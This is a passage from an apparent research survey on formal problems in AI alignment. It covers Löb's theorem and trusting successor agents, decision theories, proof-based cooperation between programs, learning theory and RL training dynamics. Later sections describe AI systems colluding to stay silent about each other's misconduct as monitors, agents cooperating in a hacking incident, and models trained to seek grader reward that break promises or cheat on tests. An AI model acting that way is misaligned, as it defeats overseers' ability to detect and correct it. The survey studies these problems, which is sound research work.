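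Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA has no proof of φ. If PA has no proof of φ, then adding ¬φ cannot produce a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. So ¬φ contradicts PA, and PA proves φ.

Many standard formal models of knowledge assume that agents know whatever follows from what they know, know that they know it, and know only truths. If the agents can also form sentences about their own knowledge, Löb's theorem implies that they know every sentence, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of the most common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and proposes two replacements that do not.

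### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Suppose a control program A takes an action only after proving in a system T, such as PA, that the action is safe. A is considering whether to hand over to a faster program B, which follows the same rule and also uses T. From B's code, A can prove that B will take action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, A needs to prove, for every action b that B might take,

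□(b is safe) → (b is safe).

By Löb's theorem, a proof system T can prove the statement "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved this statement for every possible action, it would prove that flying into a crowd is safe. An agent that must prove a successor's proofs sound before accepting it therefore cannot accept one that uses the same proof system, unless that system is unsound.

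A could instead examine B's possible actions one at a time, but then B's greater speed would not help. Limiting B to short proofs helps only a little. For any fixed limit, A can prove that B's short proofs are sound by checking every string of symbols up to that length, but with 20 symbols and a limit of 100, there are more than 10^130 strings. Shorter arguments may exist, but Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Levine lists a related open problem: if a system proves □φ → φ in k symbols, how long can its shortest proof of φ be?

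An agent can accept a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that T's proofs about safety are sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀₀ can hand over to one that uses T₉₉₉, and so on for a thousand generations. Each generation can prove slightly less than the one before, and the last cannot approve a successor. If the extra axioms matter only for questions of trust, this loss may matter little for a system that needs only a limited number of upgrades.

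Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wanted an endless chain of agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the draft contains two ways to construct such a chain so that each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

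In one of these constructions, the agents share a proof system in which the symbol κ stands for an unspecified whole number. Each agent trusts its successor's theorems after replacing κ with κ − 1. This works for goals such as avoiding accidents for the next κ steps, but the number of steps remains unspecified.

Complete trust in successors would also cause problems. Suppose an agent must make sure that a button is eventually pressed, and can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself. If it could prove that tomorrow's version will get the button pressed, it could justify doing nothing today. If every later version reasoned the same way, the button would never be pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. It suggests that a solution should permit some kinds of trust in successors and exclude others.

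Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the wider problem in *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. An agent usually cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent successor will do, just as a chess player cannot predict a stronger player's moves. So it has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor chooses. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any action that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

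### Trust without proof

Probabilities offer a way around Löb's theorem, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs, roughly in the sense that

E_now[φ | P_later(φ) > p] ≥ p.

If the inductor learned that it would later consider φ at least 95% likely, it would now give φ a probability of at least about 95%. The exact theorem holds only in the limit and uses a slightly blurred threshold. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false, because an inductor should not trust its later belief in a sentence such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%".

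Trusting one's later beliefs differs from trusting one's later actions. For actions, Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. They then look for conditions under which an agent that uses updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself.

If the agent chooses its entire policy in one step and its utility depends only on outward behaviour, self-modification cannot be strictly better, because every policy that includes self-modification behaves outwardly like some policy without it. But such an agent has already made all its decisions, so it never needs to trust the judgement of a later self.

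An agent that chooses one action at a time does need that trust, but it can have good reasons to withhold it. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability q, the expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green, so it chooses red whenever q is above two thirds. It would do better to modify itself to choose green both times.

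Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will not want to modify itself if several assumptions hold. One rules out coordination failures like the example. Another allows each self-modification to change only one decision. A third requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how strong one's next chess move will be before finding it. They present their results as preliminary sketches and hope to replace the third assumption with a realistic theory of logical uncertainty.

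### Whether trained networks face the obstacle

Löb's theorem limits agents that act only on proofs and demand a proof that their successors' proofs are sound. Current neural networks do neither. A network computes its actions using its weights, and developers decide whether to replace it mainly by testing the new version. People also change how they reason without first proving that the new way is sound.

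Even a system that relied on proofs could avoid the obstacle by using a proof checker that no version of the system may alter. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a similar restriction on which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The developers would trust the checker's axioms for the same informal reasons that mathematicians do, and no version would have to prove them sound. This seems a good answer to the narrow problem, provided the system cannot get around the restriction.

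The case for continuing this research depends on how much confidence repeated modification requires. Small risks add up over many modifications, as they do over many drone flights, and tests can rarely show that the risk per modification is low enough. The probabilistic theorems do not yet show this either, because retraining a network can change nearly all its decisions at once, and the most realistic theorem in *Understanding Trust* allows a modification to change only one.

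Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related limit that does cover trained systems. They model an agent as a program, which may include a network's weights, and study a gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. Suppose the current agent scores 0, and a proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on its own code. The replacement is written to score 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so every gate that always reaches a decision gets this case wrong. Randomizing the gate does not help, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time.

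This theorem does not rule out a safe gate. It excludes gates that accept all improvements and nothing else, but a cautious gate could still reject every harmful update along with many good ones. A gate that rejects the replacement has only missed an improvement. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs compute.

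Moser and colleagues' result on limited tests is more worrying. A gate that runs each candidate for a fixed time and chooses from a finite list can always find an update that improves the test score, if one exists. But they construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, successive updates to a drone could make it faster on ten-minute test flights by removing checks for faults that appear only after an hour. This failure does not depend on self-reference and can affect any network that developers select by test score, so it is a more immediate concern for trained systems than Löb's theorem.

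## Decision and cooperation among programs that can predict each other

An agent that maximises expected utility compares its actions by varying the action and holding the rest of the world fixed. That works for the drone choosing whether to land, because the ground does not depend on the drone's choice. But other agents' behaviour can depend on the choice. If a company runs a thousand copies of one program, they all make the same decision in the same situation. A rival who can predict a program, or read its source code, can respond to its choice before the program makes it.

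### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the $1,000,000 in B if and only if she expects the agent to take only B.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories, which differ in what the agent holds fixed when it imagines acting differently.

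- In causal decision theory, the agent varies its physical act and whatever the act causes. The predictor has already filled or not filled B. If p is the chance that B is full, taking B alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both.
- In evidential decision theory, the agent treats its act as evidence. Taking B alone makes it 99% likely that B is full, so that choice is worth $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.
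- In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent varies the output of the mathematical function that it computes. An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function, so her prediction varies too. The values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

Agents that take only B get more money on average than agents that take both boxes, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, since taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking only B. This argument has some force for software, because even a causal decision theorist would write a program that takes only B if the predictor were going to examine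 it later.

Three other problems also distinguish the theories. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the traveller will pay $1,000 after reaching the city.

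| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes only B | Takes only B |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

Some versions of evidential decision theory do smoke, but they also take both boxes. Functional decision theory earns the most across the table, but only because each problem comes with a description of what depends on the agent's decision function (the prediction, but not the lesion). A real agent would have to work out these dependencies itself.

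### Supposing that a program does something else

Working this out raises the same problem as building an agent on a logical inductor. A fixed program has only one possible output, so supposing that it gives a different one leads to a contradiction. Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for this kind of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), nobody can yet say how such an agent could learn what it needs to know, even in principle.

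Standard logic and probability theory fail here. In logic, a false statement implies every statement. In probability theory, the chance of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0, and so undefined, if the agent is certain that it will not do A.

The five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* shows how this gap can lead to a bad decision. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0.

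1. If P has a proof that the search can reach, the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and a false condition implies anything.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's proof system can verify this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

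The proof contains no error. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

Making an agent slightly uncertain about its own action does not reliably help. The agent might believe that it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and expect the damage to have other terrible results. Trying each action occasionally at random works better, because the agent sees the actual results. But *Embedded Agency* gives a case where random trials mislead. An employer who can read a security guard's character will not hire a habitual thief, but may fail to foresee, or decline to punish, a single random theft. The guard would then learn that stealing is profitable. Trial and error therefore seems reliable only for an agent whose choices others cannot predict.

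### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers can compare different programs instead of asking what a fixed program would otherwise have done. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

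CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium, because a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. But if one CliqueBot has an extra comment in its code, the two defect against each other.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA (Peano arithmetic) that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they appear to be stuck, each waiting for the other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates", with □ again meaning "PA proves".

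1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both searches succeed.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, makes cooperation possible between two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. By the same argument, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of the other's defection both defect.

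FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that PA proves only truths. It can also cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It searches for that second proof in a stronger system than PA because FairBot, for example, defects against such a program only if PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove.

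FairBot's search has no limit, so a real computer might never finish it. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copies still cooperate if each searches only proofs of up to k characters, for all k above some threshold. The proof of cooperation fits within the limit for large enough k because one general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k adds about as many characters as it takes to write k down. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two copies would cooperate, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

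Critch's theorem does not give the threshold. If it were 10^100 characters, no physical machine could use the result. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for one proof system as an open problem. Levine suggests starting with small examples in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which cooperation appears.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote the theory of these bounded programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AI agents produced most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. For their proof system, Duclaux and colleagues also answered a question from Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) about what happens when bounded FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its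 opponent defects. They showed that FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of equal length, so the two programs must act oppositely. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

The outcomes of some other pairings are unknown. Suppose a program cooperates because its search through proofs of up to k characters found nothing. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of at most k characters that this search fails. Duclaux and colleagues trace such cases to an unsolved problem in logic, which is whether a proof system can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. Logicians know only that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. The answer could decide whether FairBot cooperates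 with such a program or exploits it.

### Simulation instead of proof

Even an efficient search may find nothing useful about a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore studies programs that run their opponents. In the simplest version, a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends, with probability 1, when one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier run in the chain then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

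With three players, each simulation would start almost two more on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which set a common limit on how deep the simulations go. They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs in which every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot achieve all the equilibria available to programs that compare code, such as CliqueBot.

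The range of equilibria is a problem because the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibria include average payoffs of 1.01 each as well as 2 each.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who cannot agree on an equilibrium may still be able to agree to replace their game with one that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original. Such a replacement is called a safe Pareto improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve.

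| Player 1, Player 2 | Original pay-offs | New pay-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If each player expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, so neither will accept a coin toss between the two middle rows, which is worth 3 on average. Player 2 also has a third option, to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving is always better for Player 2, but conceding produces a total payoff of 8, whereas the other outcomes produce at most 6.

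The players use this surplus by committing to a preliminary game in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes in the real game and Player 1 gives 3 to Player 2, which leaves Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 7/12 chance that both swerve and a 5/12 chance of a real crash.

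Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling leaves preferences unchanged, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they write down what they would have done anyway, neither can end up worse off, and they need not agree on what they would have done. That they will write down the same choices is an assumption rather than a theorem, and people might dare more often when a crash means losing 2 instead of 9. The scheme also needs binding commitments and some surplus to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

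*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies safe Pareto improvements to programs that read each other's code. When their default actions would produce a wasteful conflict, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

### Collusion and guarantees about many systems

AI systems could use the same methods against the people they work for. Suppose a developer has two systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. Each system does better by reporting, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means keeping quiet, and the developer relies on the systems to defect. If each system can verify that the other will keep quiet, they can collude just as two FairBots cooperate.

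Duclaux and colleagues measured how much the systems would need to know about each other to cooperate. They gave eight simple programs partial information about their opponents and let the more successful programs spread. With programs that cooperated only when at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends on the eight programs and on how the researchers modelled information, so it can't be applied to real systems.

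Their theorem on hidden changes is more general. If each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the pure equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. Keeping AI systems opaque to one another could therefore prevent this kind of collusion. But people want to inspect AI systems, and tools for reading a network's internals might also help other AI systems predict it. Copies of one model may be able to predict each other without these tools.

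Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports on the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The incident shows that agents can collaborate to their own disadvantage, but it is not evidence that they did so by reading each other's code.

The world-model behind a guarantee about one system has to include other agents, and the guarantee may fail when those agents change. In the original game of Chicken, a program that always dares gets 5 against opponents that swerve. If a second customer buys the same program and the two copies meet, each gets −9, even though the program is the same as before.

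Guarantees that hold against every opponent avoid this problem but may be weak. FairBot is guaranteed never to cooperate with a defector, but so is a program that always defects, and two of those get 1 each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. Such a guarantee also covers only the players, so two pricing programs could treat each other fairly while keeping prices high for everyone else. Levine therefore describes cooperativeness as a property of a whole society of people and AI systems. Proving it one pair at a time would be slow, since 1,000 different programs form 499,500 pairs, not counting interactions among three or more.

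## Predicting what training produces

A developer who wants confidence in a neural network before training it can examine only the data, the architecture and the update rule. UK AISI notes that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and still differ on other inputs. Which of these functions the network learns depends on its inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some functions rather than others. These biases come from choices such as the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the data.

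Levine gives a standard example from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned to move right instead of to reach the coin, because both behaviors had earned the same reward throughout training.

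### Bounds on errors with new data

Most theory of generalisation concerns an easier problem, which is how much worse a network does on new examples from the same source as its training data. Classical bounds allow for every function the network could compute. If there are H such functions and n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most

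√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A million 16-bit weights have 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the error rate is about 10.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

More careful counting does not help, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. They trained large networks on images with random labels, and the networks still reached zero training error. With ten possible labels, nobody can predict new random labels more than 10% of the time, so the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data was 90 percentage points. A bound on this gap that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples must be at least that large, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap when the same network trains on the true labels.

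Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points with d coordinates each. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights. The network uses d weights to turn each image into a single number, which places the images along a line. Each of its n hidden units switches on just before one of the images. One can therefore choose the output weights in order along the line, using each to fit the next image's label without changing the outputs for earlier images.

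Some newer bounds replace the number of weights with the length of a compressed description of the trained network. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Zakerinia and colleagues for networks that learn several tasks together. It has the same form as the classical bound, but ln H becomes ℓ ln 2, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode all the tasks' networks jointly, and n becomes the total number of examples. If 2,000 bits are enough and there are 50,000 examples, the gap is at most 12 percentage points with 95% confidence. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits, which correctly puts the bound above 1.

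These bounds still assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. The agent that learned to move right does perfectly on every new level with the coin at the right-hand end, so even a gap of zero would not reveal its mistake.

### The volume of good solutions

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals more directly with which solution a learner reaches. For a setting w of the weights, let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's predictions from the true distribution of the data. K is zero if the predictions are exactly right. Classical statistics assumes that K is zero at a single point and rises around it like a bowl, but in a neural network, whole curves and surfaces of settings compute the same function. For instance, if all the weights out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights into it can take any value without changing the output.

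Let v(ε) be the prior probability of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks,

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is smaller, more parameter settings are near-optimal. A regular model with d parameters, whose loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, has λ = d/2 and m = 1.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by b and then by a, and the right output is always zero. The network is correct if either weight is zero, and K is proportional to a²b². Taking K = a²b², with both weights uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the volume is exactly

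v(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For ε = 10⁻⁶, about 0.8% of all settings are good enough. For the bowl K = a² + b², the share is about 0.00008%, ten thousand times smaller.

Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy Fₙ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to n examples when it averages over its prior:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term.

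Here Sₙ is the average surprise of the data to someone who knows the true distribution. The next two terms are the penalty for not knowing it. Roughly, n examples cannot rule out settings with K below 1/n. Those settings have prior probability v(1/n), whose negative logarithm is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant.

With a million examples, the penalty is 6.9 − 2.6 ≈ 4.3 for a²b² and 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters. This difference of 9.5 means the Bayesian learner assigns the data about 14,000 times more probability under the singular model, apart from constant factors. The theorem also gives the learner's expected error on new data, measured as a divergence, as about λ/n, which is half as large for a²b² as for the regular model.

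The formula also holds for the neighbourhood of each solution, with that neighbourhood's own λ. If several solutions fit equally well, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest λ. Suppose "move right" has a local λ of 8, "reach the coin" has 10, and both have m = 1. After a million levels with the coin on the right, a Bayesian learner favours moving right by a factor of about n², or 10¹², and more data of the same kind increases this factor.

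Varied data can reverse it. If the coin is sometimes elsewhere, so that moving right adds an average of 0.001 to the loss per level, the total added loss over n levels is 0.001n, while the advantage in λ offsets only 2 ln n. To a first approximation, the learner switches from moving right to reaching the coin at about 20,000 levels. Such a sudden change is called a phase transition.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

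Watanabe's theorem assumes independent examples, a true distribution that the model can represent exactly, a K that is real-analytic (very smooth) and a further condition on variance. It also requires a learner that weighs every setting by Bayes's rule. Gradient descent instead follows a single path from a random starting point, and nobody has proved that it favours a small λ in large networks. Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. This makes a connection plausible, but a method that approximates one Bayesian update may still reach a different setting after a million steps.

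Exact results about gradient descent exist for simpler systems. A deep linear network is a product of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that, from suitable starting weights, a two-matrix network of this kind learns each pattern in its data separately. If a pattern has strength s, the learned amount a follows

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, the network has half-learned a pattern of strength 1 after about 3.5τ and one of strength 0.5 after about 6.2τ. The error falls in a staircase, with long flat stretches between sudden drops. Abbe and colleagues proved that some two-layer nonlinear networks also learn in stages, but the networks that developers actually use are far beyond such analysis.

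For those networks, researchers estimate λ by starting from the trained weights, running gradient descent with added noise so that the weights vary nearby, and measuring the average rise in loss. At the right noise level, the total loss over n examples rises by about λ ln n. With a million examples, ln n is about 13.8, so a rise of 691 gives an estimate of about 50. The result is a local learning coefficient, which describes the solution that training reached rather than the whole model.

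According to Levine, this estimate jumps at particular moments in training, when new structure forms inside the network. So far the validation is preliminary and has used fairly small networks, although related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents, with regret in place of K. It proves that the local learning coefficient governs how a generalised posterior over policies concentrates, which suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld, a small simulated maze, regret fell sharply as the estimated coefficient rose.

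That agreement is encouraging, but the theory behind it is incomplete. During each flat stretch of training, a deep linear network is near a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in some direction, but the local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum. Levine lists it as an open problem to define the right quantity at a saddle and to determine whether it actually increases as the loss falls.

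Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this matters for safety in a 2025 position paper that Levine refers to. Two networks, they say, can do equally well on training data while computing their answers in different ways, so tests alone cannot give assurance. A science of alignment would therefore need to explain how structure in the data produces structure in the network, and how that structure determines behaviour on new inputs.

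The premise is hard to dispute, since the coin agent is an example of it. It is less clear whether singular learning theory can supply the explanation. A small λ indicates that a solution is simple, but as Levine points out, nothing in the theory implies that the simple solution is the intended one. In the example above, the theory predicts the shortcut. λ is also a single number, so two mechanisms with different goals could have the same value. UK AISI still lists it as an open question whether such measurements can predict changes in a model's honesty. These measurements might be most useful for alerting developers to points in training that need a closer look.

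### Which motives reinforcement learning favours

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than supervised learning because the agent's actions determine what data it sees, so the data change as the policy improves. Reinforcement learning also adds a grader, a program that scores the agent's work, and a capable model can learn to predict what the grader will reward. A reward-seeker is a model that acts on those predictions instead of on what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker looks the same as a model that acts on its developers' intentions.

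Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any property that some of a model's outputs have, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework splits the change in a trait's frequency during training into separate, measurable pressures. The team has tested it on several training pipelines. They aim to find which pressures make a harmful trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause.

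A simplified model shows the most basic pressure. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers to one prompt have a trait, and those answers earn Δ more reward on average. If each update raises the probability of an answer in proportion to its reward and then rescales, p grows at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)Δ.

A trait with a frequency of 50% spreads 25 times as fast as a trait with the same advantage but a frequency of 1%. The model's tendencies before reinforcement learning starts can therefore matter a great deal. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies such "rich-get-richer" effects.

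When a model trains on many tasks, an update on one task also changes its behaviour on others. Suppose that in each task 10% of the model's answers use a skill specific to that task and 0.01% use reward-seeking, which works on every task. Suppose also that both strategies receive the same reward, and that each update multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by e^0.01. After 1,000 updates on a single task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the specific skill is still 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If developers instead spread the 1,000 updates evenly over ten tasks, each specific skill grows by a factor of only e¹, while reward-seeking grows by e¹⁰ and becomes about eight times as common as the specific skill in each task.

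Van der Weij and colleagues likewise predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. When variety and initial rarity are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking dominates from those where it doesn't.

 

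The example with ten tasks assumes that reward-seeking transfers perfectly and earns as much reward as real skill, which may not be true. Other strategies can also be general. One reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL* that arithmetic works in many environments too. Varied training should therefore also favour honest general skills. Which general strategy wins depends on starting frequencies and rewards that nobody can yet calculate in advance.

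Some features of reinforcement learning are easier to predict. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found, across 13 language models, that the most important part of the change in weights follows a nearly straight line during training. Extending that line from early training gave models with more than 96% of the reasoning performance they would have had after full training. But two models could reason equally well while pursuing different goals, so predicting reasoning performance is not enough to predict goals.

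### An experiment on reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

Asking a model what it would do for its grader is unreliable, because the model may recognise the test. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

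The two parties had to have opposed preferences. In early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that EU law favoured it, because it inferred that the leadership would favour it too. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

In the main test of honesty, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

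| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. It already broke its promises close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. The opposite belief made it keep its promises, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred completion.

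The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training on 14 coding evaluations with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the increase varied between evaluations. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed little. In a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

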